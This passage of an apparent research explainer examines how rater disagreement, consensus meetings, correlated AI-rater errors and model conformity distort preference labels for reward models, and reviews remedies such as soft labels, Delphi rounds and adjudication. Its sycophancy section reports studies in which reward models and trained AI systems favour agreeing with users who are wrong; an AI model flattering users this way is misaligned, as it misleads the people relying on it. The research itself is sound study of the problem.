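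The raters had particular trouble deciding whether the passages supported an answer. They agreed 84.3% of the time, but kappa was only 0.379 because they labelled most answers as fully supported.

The test shows that a different AI rater would seldom have reversed a preference, though it might have removed many of the harder pairs. It does not show that the preferences are correct. Experts wrote the questions and reference answers, but no legal expert checked the AI raters' labels, and Franzone and colleagues acknowledge that agreement among AI raters does not replace such a check. They also do not explain how they combined the other three raters' labels, and a majority vote of three would probably be steadier than any one rater.

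### What human curation adds

The Skywork researchers compared AI labels with human ones while building a dataset of 40 million preference pairs. Fewer than 20 trained people, including some of the researchers, produced the reference labels. They could use search engines and AI tools but had to make the final judgement themselves. The researchers then relabelled the same cases in four ways and measured how well each agreed with the reference labels.

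| Method | Objective cases | Subjective cases |
|---|---|---|
| AI raters alone | 75% | 63% |
| AI raters with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-labelled cases as examples | 93% | 84% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |

AI raters alone did worst, especially on subjective cases. But the comparison favours methods that combine people with AI, because the reference labels were made that way. The examples also came from the same set of reference labels, so the AI raters may have learned these particular people's conventions.

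The reward models provide a separate check. Liu, Zeng and colleagues started with a reward model trained on a small set of filtered data, then added more preference pairs. The model's average score on outside tests rose by 2.3 points when people filtered the new pairs, but by only 0.1 points, which may be chance, when AI raters alone filtered them. The researchers could not afford to use the newest reasoning models at scale, so stronger AI raters might narrow this difference.

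### Agreement and shared errors

The AI raters in *TaP* agreed with one another on 90% to 96% of response pairs, while the human raters agreed on 77% to 80%. The researchers took the high agreement as a sign of reliability. They may be partly right, since people agreed with the AI raters slightly more often (83% on average) than with each other (78%). This would happen if the AI raters followed common human preferences more consistently than any one person does.

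But AI raters can also agree because they were trained on similar text in similar ways, which may have taught them the same mistakes.

Researchers can separate shared errors from shared accuracy by looking only at questions that two models both get wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) did this with multiple-choice tests in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Across 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when from different companies.

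If an AI rater would make the same false claim as the model it is scoring, it will mark that model's response as correct. Kim and colleagues found that, for this reason, AI raters overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves.

Shared errors also limit how accurate a majority vote can be. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting gave no way to tell which one.

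Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the errors that models, including some recent commercial ones, share on preference comparisons. The table shows their results for 400 pairs from a version of the RewardBench test. Open-weight models are models anyone can download and run.

| Panel | Average accuracy of one rater | Correlation of errors | Effective number of raters | Accuracy of the vote |
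|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.77 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Six leading models and the five small ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

A vote among the three commercial models, which came from different companies, was barely more accurate than the models were on average. Mixing companies did not make errors more independent. Errors by leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for three Google models. Including the small models added more independent information but also more mistakes, and the vote was slightly less accurate than with the three commercial models alone.

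On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, the three commercial models averaged 71% accuracy, and their vote was right 68.0% of the time. Some of their shared errors may be mistakes in the reference labels. If three accurate models all reject a label, a developer has good reason to check it.

A unanimous panel can also be wrong. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine AI raters judged how the two sentences in a pair related in meaning, and the majority answer of 100 people counted as correct. The AI raters were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 pairs and wrong on 9.1% of those. Nine independent raters with the same individual accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

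People also share errors, though perhaps fewer. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecast errors of three language models had an average correlation of 0.77. The researchers cite a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier work with different questions. Three forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, compared with about 2.1 at a correlation of 0.2.

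Panels can still be better than a single rater chosen at random. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), groups of three different models had 37.0% less bias than the average single model when rating sentiment and 34.6% less when rating toxicity. Using more than three models helped little. A developer who already knows which model is best may gain nothing from a panel, but often nobody knows this in advance.

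### Conformity in groups of models

These voting panels at least keep each rater from seeing the others' answers. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026), 23 open-weight models answered questions alone, then answered again after reading that several other models all agreed on a different answer. When a model had been right and the group was wrong, the model dropped its right answer on 22.8% of multiple-choice questions and 71.0% of factual questions without options.

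A smaller majority can have less influence. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) adapted Asch's experiments by having one model answer alongside six others. In one version, Llama3-70B's conformity rate fell from 69.9% to 32.6% when the majority shrank from six to three. A single dissenter did not reliably reduce conformity, although it had in Asch's experiments. In another version, Qwen2-72B's conformity rate rose from 30.0% to 39.9% when the majority shrank from six to five.

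Newer models also conform. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), all the leading models tested did so, especially when the group's answer was close to their own. They hardly conformed when it was very different. Ten other participants often had no more influence than five. The researchers suggest that a few participants could therefore move a model a long way in small, plausible steps. On a rating scale, a model might move from "slightly better" to "better" and then to "much better".

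According to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), larger and more accurate models conform less to a wrong majority, most clearly when they reason step by step. Models conform more on harder tasks. If this carries over to preference comparisons, AI raters will be most likely to follow each other on close cases, where independent opinions are most useful.

A high conformity rate is not always bad, because a model should change its mind when the others are right. The study of 23 models also measured how often a model corrected a mistake after reading that the others agreed on the right answer. A model that ignored the others would never adopt their mistakes, but it would gain nothing from a debate.

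### Debate compared with voting

*Debate or Vote* (2025) analyses a mathematical model in which each debater revises its belief after reading the others' answers. A debater may become more or less confident in the correct answer on a particular case, but on average this confidence stays the same from round to round. In this model, the final vote produces most of the improvement.

Debate can make a panel's vote less accurate. If three independent AI raters are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 78.4% of the time. Suppose that before voting, each rater adopts the answer of a randomly chosen panel member, possibly its own. Each is still right 70% of the time, but the majority is right only 71.9% of the time, because raters sometimes copy the same answer.

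This example assumes that right and wrong answers are equally easy to copy. Debate should do better if right answers come with more convincing reasons, as they did when Chen and colleagues' crowd workers argued about sentences and puzzles. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes a 2025 proof by Hu and others that debate can beat a majority vote under certain conditions. The two results are compatible because their assumptions differ.

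In practice, the benefit can be small. *HCP-MAD* (2026) tested a debate method on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Accuracy was 52.53% when independent models decided the final stage by simple majority vote, and 54.04% when models that had reviewed the debate also voted and the method weighted the votes. These percentages fit a test of 198 questions, so the difference is probably just three questions. *HCP-MAD* also found that longer debates brought little benefit, because some debaters swapped answers and others stayed deadlocked.

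### Which human problems carry over

AI raters on a panel also conform, but perhaps for different reasons than people do. A model that follows the majority may be treating the other answers as evidence, or it may have learned from human writing and feedback to agree with people. The experiments do not show that models fear embarrassment, so hiding a model's name, which can protect a nervous person, might make no difference.

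Fatigue, pay and the wish to go home have no direct counterpart among AI raters. An AI rater loses no wages by holding out for another round, and the developer can start each case afresh so that the rater doesn't remember who refused to give way last time. But the developer pays for every round and may end a debate early to save money.

Influence is also easier to measure in an AI panel. A developer can give a model the same case with and without the other raters' answers, and repeat each version many times to allow for random variation. Human raters may remember their first answer, so a developer cannot repeat the test with them in the same way.

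## What a skewed consensus teaches the model

The developer trains the reward model on the label that raters record after settling a disagreement, whether those raters are people or AI models. The training data leaves out the discussion, so a label that everyone supported counts the same as one that a tired rater gave in to.

### How a split becomes a strong preference

The formula that turns two scores into a probability, P(A beats B) = σ(R(A) − R(B)), is called the Bradley–Terry model and dates from 1952. It is still the most common basis for training reward models, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to every score would change nothing. Solving the formula for this difference shows what the model learns when a share p of the ratings favours A:

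R(A) − R(B) = ln(p / (1 − p))

If 6 of 10 ratings favour A, the fitted difference between the scores of A and B is ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41. Suppose the raters then meet, and three of the four who preferred B switch to A. Now 9 of 10 ratings favour A, and the difference is ln 9 = 2.20, more than five times as large. The model learns a strong preference even though the raters were initially divided. If the three switched because a colleague showed them that B cites a source that doesn't exist, 2.20 is the better figure. If they switched only to finish the meeting, 2.20 is too high, but the training data look the same in both cases.

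Few projects collect ten ratings per case, but a reward model also learns from what many similar cases have in common. Suppose 60% of raters prefer bullet points to a plain paragraph. If one rater labels each case, bullet points win 60% of the labels. If three raters take a majority vote, bullet points win 64.8%, so even a fair vote exaggerates the preference a little. If two raters meet to agree on a label and the one who prefers bullet points always prevails, bullet points win 84% of the time, whenever at least one of the two prefers them. The fitted difference in reward between the two formats is 0.41 with single raters, 0.61 with the vote, and 1.66 with the meetings.

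### Scattered errors and errors in one direction

Random mistakes do less damage than one would expect from their number. Suppose raters accidentally record the wrong response in 6% of cases. The share of ratings favouring A then falls from 60% to 58.8%. The fitted difference shrinks from 0.41 to 0.36, but the model still scores A higher.

Suppose that raters are evenly divided between long and short responses, except for one persistent rater who favours long ones. This rater sits in 30% of the meetings and changes 20% of the labels there from the shorter response to the longer. That changes 6% of all labels (0.30 × 0.20), so the longer response wins 56% of the time instead of 50%, and the model learns a difference of 0.24 where there should be none.

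More data of the same kind does not remove this shift. With 100 comparisons, the share of wins for the longer response typically varies by about 5 percentage points by chance, so a result of 56% would be weak evidence of a preference for length. With 10,000 comparisons, it varies by only half a point. The average is still 56% because the additional meetings include the same rater or others with the same habit, so the larger dataset only lets the model learn the wrong preference more precisely.

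Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, apply the same multiplication to raters under strain, who might come to favour responses that offer immediate comfort. In one example, 20% of ratings come from strained raters whose preferences have shifted by 15 percentage points, so the overall shift is 3 points.

Raters who work together may also make similar errors, so that in the paper's example, 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. The 3-point shift would remain even if all 1,000 were independent. The paper proposes a hypothesis with illustrative numbers and contains no evidence that strain has changed real preference labels.

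Careless ratings can also be biased in one direction. In the PluriHarms data, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower, on a 100-point scale, than the more consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the gap in scores may come from how consistency was measured, since someone who scores almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

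In an experiment in *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a systematic shift in the ratings barely affected a reward model's test results, while random labels made them worse. The model scored 80.4% on RewardBench with a quarter of the labels random and 72.2% with three-quarters random. This seems to suggest that systematic errors do less harm than random ones, but the researchers describe their shift as a calibration error, which probably had little to do with what the responses contained. A preference for length is different because the reward model can detect length and learn to reward it. A test made up mostly of clear-cut pairs might not reveal this.

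### From scores to behaviour

Reinforcement learning can enlarge a small bias in the scores. Developers usually penalise the language model for moving too far from its starting point, and λ is the strength of this penalty. In the ideal solution that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use, an unearned advantage of Δr in the score multiplies the odds of the favoured response by

exp(Δr / λ)

The long-answer rater's shift of 0.24 multiplies the odds of the longer response by 1.3 if λ is 1, and by 11 if λ is 0.1. Real training only approximates this solution. Still, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) warns that raters' subtle biases, such as giving too much weight to the beginning of a response, can easily pass to the final model.

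The best-studied example is sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with users who are wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows mathematically how raters' liking for agreement can pass into the reward model and then into the AI's behaviour. The analysis assumes unlimited data, so the effect it describes cannot be caused by a shortage of ratings.

In one analysis, the reward model favours agreement if the average of ln(p / (1 − p)) is above zero, where p is the share of people who prefer an agreeing response to one that corrects the user. Lopsided results count heavily in this average. A pair in which 90% prefer agreement contributes 2.20, which outweighs five pairs in which only 40% do (−0.41 each). So a few meetings that turn narrow splits into near-unanimity could outweigh many cases in which raters mildly preferred the opposite.

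Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models on questions where the user suggests a wrong answer. They scored 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. For roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. The researchers also generated several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As they generated more responses, the one they kept agreed with the user more often on the prompts where agreement scored higher, and less often on the others. The experiment started with finished reward models, so it shows how biased scores affect behaviour but not which raters or procedures caused the bias.

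No study found so far traces a trained model's behaviour to dominance in a consensus meeting, so the size of any such effect is unknown. Researchers could test for it by having raters judge the same cases alone and then in meetings, training one model on each set of labels, and comparing how the two models behave.

### How reward models treat divided cases

Studies of independent ratings show how much disagreement a single label can hide. For *Diverging Preferences* (2025, first released in 2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues obtained the individual ratings behind two datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses with four raters each. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five raters each, including those NVIDIA had filtered out because raters disagreed.

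The researchers counted a pair as divided if raters preferred different responses, unless all the preferences were slight. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were divided. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some raters on each side considered their choice significantly better.

Zhang and colleagues then read samples of the divided pairs to find out why raters had disagreed. The most common causes were:

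| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request with more than one reasonable meaning | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Different ways of refusing a request | 20% | 0% |

The percentages overlap because disagreement over a pair can have several causes. In one example, a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response discussed the considerations in 356 words, and the other said in 53 words that it depends on the person. Since length is the most common cause in both datasets, a rater who always argues for the longer response would have many divided cases to win.

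The researchers trained some reward models on the majority labels and others on every individual rating. On MultiPref pairs where the raters agreed, the model trained on majority labels gave its preferred response an average probability of 79%, compared with 67% for the model trained on every rating. Using all the ratings made the model less certain, but its preferences were still about as strong on pairs where raters disagreed as on pairs where they agreed.

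Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a small difference in scores could identify the seriously divided pairs. The models scored between 0.44 and 0.49 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One reason may be that the difference can be small both when everyone finds the responses equally good and when half the raters strongly prefer one and half the other.

Models that predicted both an average score and how much opinions would vary did somewhat better, though still far from perfectly, scoring 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. They were no less accurate at predicting raters' choices.

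Using an AI rater would not have avoided the problem. The AI rater that Zhang and colleagues tested chose a winner in 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs on which people disagreed, about as often as when they agreed (73.1%). On HelpSteer2, it chose a winner a little less often when people disagreed (57.3%) than when they agreed (64.6%).

### Training on soft labels

A soft label gives the reward model the division of ratings instead of one winner. If c is the share of raters who chose A and p is the probability that the model gives to A, the penalty during training is

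−[c ln p + (1 − c) ln(1 − p)]

With a single label for A, c is 1, and raising the model's probability from 60% to 90% lowers the penalty from 0.51 to 0.11. With a soft label of 60%, the same increase raises the penalty from 0.67 to 0.98. The penalty is lowest when the model predicts 60%, which brings the fitted difference back to 0.41. The developer must calculate the soft label from ratings people gave before any discussion, because a soft label taken after the meeting would be 90%.

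Soft labels do not reliably make reward models more accurate. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares them with majority labels on several datasets. The table shows the accuracy of the paper's mid-sized models on RewardBench and PPE-P, two reward-model benchmarks.

| Training data | Test | Soft labels | Majority labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | RewardBench | 71.7% | 75.9% |
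| MultiPref | PPE-P | 59.3% | 57.1% |
| HelpSteer3 | RewardBench | 79.4% | 77.7% |
| HelpSteer3 | PPE-P | 60.9% | 60.3% |

In *ResponseRank* (2025), a model trained on soft labels scored 0.4 percentage points lower on RewardBench than one trained on ordinary labels, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers say that soft labels can be hard to use effectively.

Accuracy on such tests measures whether the reward model picks the right winner, though, and soft labels are mainly meant to stop it from being too sure. Fang and colleagues found a clearer advantage when they used the MultiPref reward models to train a language model. The quality of its responses soon declined with majority labels, as it learned to exploit flaws in the reward model, but held up better with soft labels. The researchers measured quality with another, larger reward model, so people might not have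 noticed the same difference.

A soft label still cannot tell the model whether a small difference means indifference or strong division. Fang and colleagues therefore gave each response an average score r and a spread s, with

P(A beats B) = Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ plays the same role as σ. Comparisons alone cannot determine these numbers, because doubling every score and every spread leaves all the probabilities the same. The researchers solved this by also labelling whether each response exceeded a low and a high standard of quality.

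With these extra labels from an AI rater, accuracy on RewardBench for the MultiPref data rose from 71.7% with soft labels alone to 80.4%, but accuracy on PPE-P fell slightly, from 59.3% to 58.2%. The extra labels also reflect the AI rater's opinion of each response, so they may have helped for reasons unrelated to modelling disagreement.

### Several reward models instead of one

A developer can also train several reward models that disagree in the same proportions as people do. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) call a set of reward models pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses A and B, the weighted share of models that score A higher equals the share of raters who prefer A. If 60% of raters prefer A, models with 60% of the total weight should give A the higher score.

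No efficient method can always find a perfect set of reward models (under a standard assumption in computer science), but a small set can come close. One practical method trains the first reward model on the raters' vote shares, trains the next on the remaining error, and repeats. It does not need to know who gave which rating.

The researchers compared these sets with an ideal single model, one that always picks the majority's answer. When 60% prefer A, the ideal model is wrong about the other 40%, so its squared error is 0.4², or 0.16. Across four datasets, sets of two to four models often had a lower average error than the ideal model, and the gains tapered off at around six models.

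This result is weaker than it may seem, because the single model in the comparison could not represent uncertainty. An ordinary reward model trained on soft labels can also predict 60%, and the comparison doesn't show that a set of models would do better than that model.

The vote shares are also rough estimates, because a few raters can easily miss a real division of opinion. If 60% of people prefer A but only four rate the case, as in MultiPref, the share among those four has an average squared error of 0.06.

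If a project records who gave each rating, it can model the raters individually. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, did this for seven tasks, identifying hate speech and each of six emotions. Their approach performed as well as or better than training on majority labels, and its uncertainty estimates matched the raters' disagreements more closely than standard measures did.

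They point out that majority labels can contradict one another when different people rate similar texts. One group may call a phrase hateful while another accepts it, even if every rater is consistent. Consensus labels from separate pairs of raters could have the same problem. But the method needs many ratings from each person. The 18 raters in the hate speech data labelled an average of 4,807 posts each, far more than HelpSteer3's raters did.

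### The case for one label

Some disagreements arise because a rater made a mistake, and a soft label preserves that mistake. In the rice case, Maya preferred the correct warning and Tom preferred the response with the false claim about reheating. A soft label of 50% would train the reward model to score the two responses equally, so it would learn nothing from this pair about avoiding dangerous advice. A discussion that uncovered the error would produce a better label than averaging their first ratings.

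Nobody knows how many disagreements are of this kind. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the human labels in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset are noisy, but some of these may reflect unusual preferences rather than errors. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreements they studied to individual preferences.

Other ratings may not express a preference. In 25 of the 44 cases where a rater scored an identical response inconsistently, Ghafouri and colleagues concluded that the content gave the rater no basis for a stable preference. A soft label built from such ratings would make arbitrary scores look like disagreement.

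A product may also need to behave consistently when people disagree. Suppose 60% of raters want a chatbot to refuse a request for dangerous instructions and 40% want it to comply. A chatbot that matched these proportions would comply 40% of the time, so someone who asked five times would have a 92% chance of getting the instructions. Halpern and colleagues accept that matching public opinion is not always appropriate, and that a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer on contested or sensitive subjects. In such cases the developer can set the policy, as in Coyne's extension model, and ask raters only whether each response follows it.

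## Ways to limit social distortion

Once training begins, nobody can tell which labels came from raters who gave in to social pressure, so developers have to address that pressure while raters are working. Researchers have tested most remedies on forecasts, general-knowledge questions and online comments, and it is uncertain how much they would help with rating AI responses.

### Rating alone first

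The cheapest remedy is to have each rater record a rating alone and hide it until the others have finished. This stops the first person to speak from influencing the others' initial ratings. It may also make raters less likely to yield to social pressure, as it did for the students who wrote down their answers in Deutsch and Gerard's experiment. A project that already pays two raters per case only has to keep their original ratings.

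The physicians and grant reviewers rated alone first, but discussion still brought their ratings closer mainly to those of their own colleagues. Keeping the first ratings lets the developer see which raters changed their minds, but it doesn't stop raters from doing so for bad reasons.

### Reasons without names

Raters can also read each other's reasons without knowing who wrote them, then rate again. This hides a colleague's seniority, accent and impatience, but not their vocabulary.

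It matters a good deal whether raters see each other's reasons or only the group's average. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, describe their own experiment, in which people revised their forecasts after seeing the group's average and median, other people's reasons, or nothing new. Those who read reasons changed their forecasts less than the others did, but their changes tended to be improvements, and their accuracy rose the most. An average alone shows raters only that they are in the minority, which puts pressure on them to conform without giving them a reason to change their ratings.

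The best-known procedure of this kind is the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, designed in the 1950s. It usually works like this:

1. Panel members answer a questionnaire alone and anonymously.
2. A facilitator sends everyone the average or median answer, preferably with the members' reasons.
3. The members answer again, usually for two or three rounds in all.
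4. The facilitator takes the average or median of the last answers as the panel's judgement.

In the rice case, Maya and Tom would each get back both ratings, Maya's −1 and Tom's 3, with a note that one response wrongly says reheating makes the rice safe. Tom could check the claim and change his rating without having to admit to a colleague that he had stopped reading. They don't have to agree at the end. OTexts' *The Delphi method* explains that the rounds can stop once the answers vary little enough.

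Rowe and Wright count 12 studies in which Delphi panels were more accurate than the averaged judgments of people who had no contact, two in which they were less accurate and two ties. Delphi panels were more accurate than ordinary meetings in five studies and less accurate in one, with one tie. *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), an earlier review, reports the same counts except for a second tie with meetings, and finds no consistent advantage over other structured methods. These counts don't show how large the improvements were. Many of the studies also used students and simplified versions of the method.

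Even anonymous panel members feel some pressure to agree. Bolger and Wright, in *Improving the Delphi process*, warn that a panel member's confidence may signal status instead of expertise. A developer could therefore collect each rater's confidence without showing it to the other raters.

A larger panel may not help. In *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023) found that the number of other opinions people saw affected how likely they were to revise a forecast, but not how much their forecasts improved.

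The main drawbacks of rating in rounds are delay and the demand on a facilitator's time. Each round lasts until the slowest member answers, and members tend to drop out as the rounds go on. Extra rounds bring little benefit. In one study that Rowe and Wright cite, results improved up to the fourth round, while in another accuracy fell after the third.

### A third person who decides

Structured adjudication, in which a third person settles the disagreement, keeps raters from winning through persistence. A stubborn rater gains nothing by holding out, and a tired one can stop arguing without giving in. To keep status out of the decision, the adjudicator can read the response, the guideline and both raters' reasons before learning who the raters are. The adjudicator then records the ruling and the reason for it.

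Suppose two raters are each right on 80% of clear-cut cases and their errors are independent. They are both right on 64% of cases and disagree on 32%. If an adjudicator decides the disputed cases and is right on 90% of them, 92.8% of the final labels are correct. If a third ordinary rater decides them instead, 89.6% are correct. Neither method corrects the 4% of cases that both raters got wrong.

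If one adjudicator settles every dispute, that person's biases affect all of the rulings, so a second adjudicator should also rule on a sample of the disputes. Little evidence shows that adjudication works better than a vote. Hazra and colleagues, for example, had a senior researcher settle the remaining differences, but their results don't show whether those rulings were better than a third rater's vote.

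An expert's ruling is also less conclusive than it seems when the dispute is about the standard itself. Chen and Zhang (2023) write in *Judgment Sieve* that experts, too, may disagree about what the criteria should be, citing a 2019 study of structured adjudication in medicine by Schaekermann and others.

### Rules for later raters

In Chen and Zhang's method, raters who disagree must propose a written guideline that would prevent the same disagreement among other people. They don't have to settle the case in front of them.

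The method first separates cases that individual raters find ambiguous from cases on which raters disagree. Each rater marks a range of acceptable scores instead of a single score. The ambiguity of a case is the average width of these ranges, on a scale from 0 to 1. To measure how far one rater agrees with another, the researchers take the share of the first rater's range that overlaps with the second's and subtract the share expected by chance, which equals the width of the second rater's range. Disagreement is the negative of this figure.

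Suppose one rater accepts toxicity scores from 0.1 to 0.3 for a comment and another accepts 0.7 to 0.9. Ambiguity is only 0.2. Disagreement is also 0.2 because the ranges don't overlap, so the raters have something to discuss. If their ranges are instead 0.2 to 0.8 and 0.3 to 0.9, ambiguity is 0.6 and disagreement is −0.23. These raters are unsure, but their views are compatible, so more information about the comment would help them more than arguing about it.

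Chen and Zhang tested this on 50 pairs of words, which workers rated for similarity, and 50 online comments, which they rated for toxicity. For each task, one set of 25 workers rated the original items. A second set also saw context, such as the earlier comment that a reply addressed. A third set saw guidelines that other workers had written after discussing their disagreements in small groups. The 40 people in those discussions produced 11 guidelines, after the researchers removed duplicates. Each participant earned $20 for about an hour, or at least $73 per guideline in total.

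For the 10% of items with the most disagreement, the guidelines reduced disagreement by 22.2% for word pairs and 11.2% for comments. Some of this drop would have happened anyway, because items that look extreme in one round of ratings tend to look less extreme in the next. However, the workers who saw context also gave new ratings, and their disagreement on these items did not fall significantly. The guidelines therefore probably had a real effect, though this comparison covers only five of the 50 items in each task.

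Across all the items, the guidelines had no significant effect, and average disagreement rose slightly. One guideline was that statements about policies, as opposed to people, are not toxic, but this helps with few comments. Others were vague. For example, one rule was that two words are more similar if one is a cause of the other, but raters could still argue about what counts as a cause.

The researchers also simulated a project that added context only to the most ambiguous tenth of items and guidelines only to the most disputed tenth. Both kinds of uncertainty fell on average, but not significantly.

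When two raters settle a single case, they produce one label, and the next pair may decide a similar case differently. People who were not at the meeting can apply a written rule, so it can improve between-group reliability. The later workers in this experiment had no colleague to please, so if they agreed more, it was because of the written rule.

A written rule can also spread a dominant rater's opinion. If a rater persuades a colleague that longer answers are more helpful, and they write this into the guidelines, the opinion changes thousands of labels instead of one. Developers should therefore test a proposed rule with raters who didn't help write it, and relabel earlier cases if they adopt it.

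### A neutral chair and a private last word

A neutral chair can stop one person from taking over, and a private final rating lets a rater who was outtalked record what they still think. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a study that used both. People read a debate in which two copies of an AI model defended opposite claims about an unfamiliar subject, such as mirror life. Each person chose the claim they thought true, then joined a discussion of two to four people. A coordinator encouraged everyone to speak and closed the discussion after three to ten minutes. Afterward, each person answered again individually.

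Accuracy was 62.99% before the discussion and 62.20% after it. These percentages fit a group of 127 people, so the difference is one answer. The discussion did no measurable harm, but added nothing to what people had learned from the debate. The study had no comparison group without a coordinator, so the coordinator may still have prevented some harm.

Carro and colleagues highlight voting, which they calculated from answers people had already given. A majority vote was right 43.06% of the time before people read the debates and 62.50% afterwards. This was the largest gain, apart from a similar one when votes were weighted by each person's confidence. But individuals in the discussion groups ended with almost the same accuracy as the majority vote, having started higher, at 51.97%. Confidence-weighted votes were right 65.28% of the time. Confidence was informative here, at least when people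 reported it privately. Answers with a confidence of 85 or more out of 100 were right 75.0% of the time.

The same researchers tested the effect of requiring agreement on panels of three copies of an AI model. They instructed some copies to start from a false belief. When the panel had to reach a consensus, copies in the minority switched sides 53.8% of the time, compared with 25.1% when each could give its own final answer. Requiring consensus also lowered accuracy from 48.96% to 44.04%. People may respond differently, but a developer that uses AI panels has good reason not to require agreement.

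In the nominal group technique, people make estimates, discuss them, and then estimate again in private. Rowe and Wright found mixed results in studies comparing it with Delphi. The nominal group technique did better in some studies, Delphi did better in one, and others found no notable difference. Delphi is easier to arrange because the panel doesn't have to meet.

Adding a chair to a ten-minute meeting of two raters increases the paid time from 20 minutes to 30. Having the raters give their final ratings privately takes only seconds, but they may still disagree on the label. The developer can then send the case to an adjudicator or record a soft label.

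### Several small discussions

Discussion often makes separate groups' answers diverge, which is a problem when each case gets only one meeting. If several groups discuss each case separately, their errors can partly cancel. *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) reports a test of this with an audience of 5,180 people at an event in Buenos Aires.

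The audience had 20 seconds to answer each of eight numerical questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Groups of five then had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of them. A sixth person wrote down each group's answers but had instructions to stay out of the discussion. Everyone then answered all eight questions again alone. The main analysis covers the 1,400 people in the 280 groups with complete answers.

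The average of four groups' agreed answers had 49.2% less error than the average of all 1,400 first answers. A second chance to think does not explain the improvement, because error fell by less than 3% on the questions nobody discussed. The result also held in a laboratory, where four groups of students did better than the average first answer of the whole audience.

One group's answer, however, was no better than the average of five independent ones. A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. The expected squared error of an average is the square of the shared bias, plus the variance divided by the number of groups. Suppose the average of five people who have not talked has a bias of 2 and a variance of 1, while the answer of five who have talked has a bias of 1 and a variance of 4. With one group, the expected squared error is 5 either way (4 + 1 or 1 + 4). With four groups, it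 is 4.25 without discussion and 2 with it. Without discussion, it cannot fall below 4, the square of the shared bias, even with thousands of estimates.

Navajas and colleagues observed this pattern. The groups' agreed answers were less biased than the average of their members' first answers. After discussion, opinions varied less within groups but more between them. The groups outperformed a large crowd whose members had not discussed anything, so the experiment doesn't show how well one large meeting would have done.

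The average of the private answers people gave after the discussion was even more accurate overall than the average of the agreed answers, though this varied by question. Averages that took each answer from a different group had 26% less error than averages of the same number of answers from complete groups.

That last result is the nearest evidence for changing raters' partners regularly. Regular partners tend to share errors, even in the ratings they give before talking. Based on the physicians' figures on the cause of harm, the average of two separate ratings has a reliability of about 0.49 if the physicians are regular partners and 0.53 if they are not. Changing partners takes some scheduling and gives up the ease of working with a familiar colleague. It also pairs a dominant rater with more people, which should make the dominance easier to detect but won't stop it.

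Holding several meetings per case is expensive. If each rating takes 12 minutes and each discussion takes five, four pairs of raters would need 136 minutes of paid work, enough for 11 independent ratings. The cost may be justified for a small set of test cases that many later decisions depend on. The benefit should be greatest for questions with a right answer.

### An audit for one team

Since no remedy is certain to work, a developer should check whether dominance is affecting its own labels. It could run this audit:

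1. Keep every rating from before and after discussion, along with the written reasons.
2. Compute each rater's average influence weight over many disagreements.
3. Mix in cases with known answers and compare the weights with the accuracy of the raters' first ratings.
4. Send a random sample of discussed cases to a second group that follows the same procedure without seeing the first group's labels.

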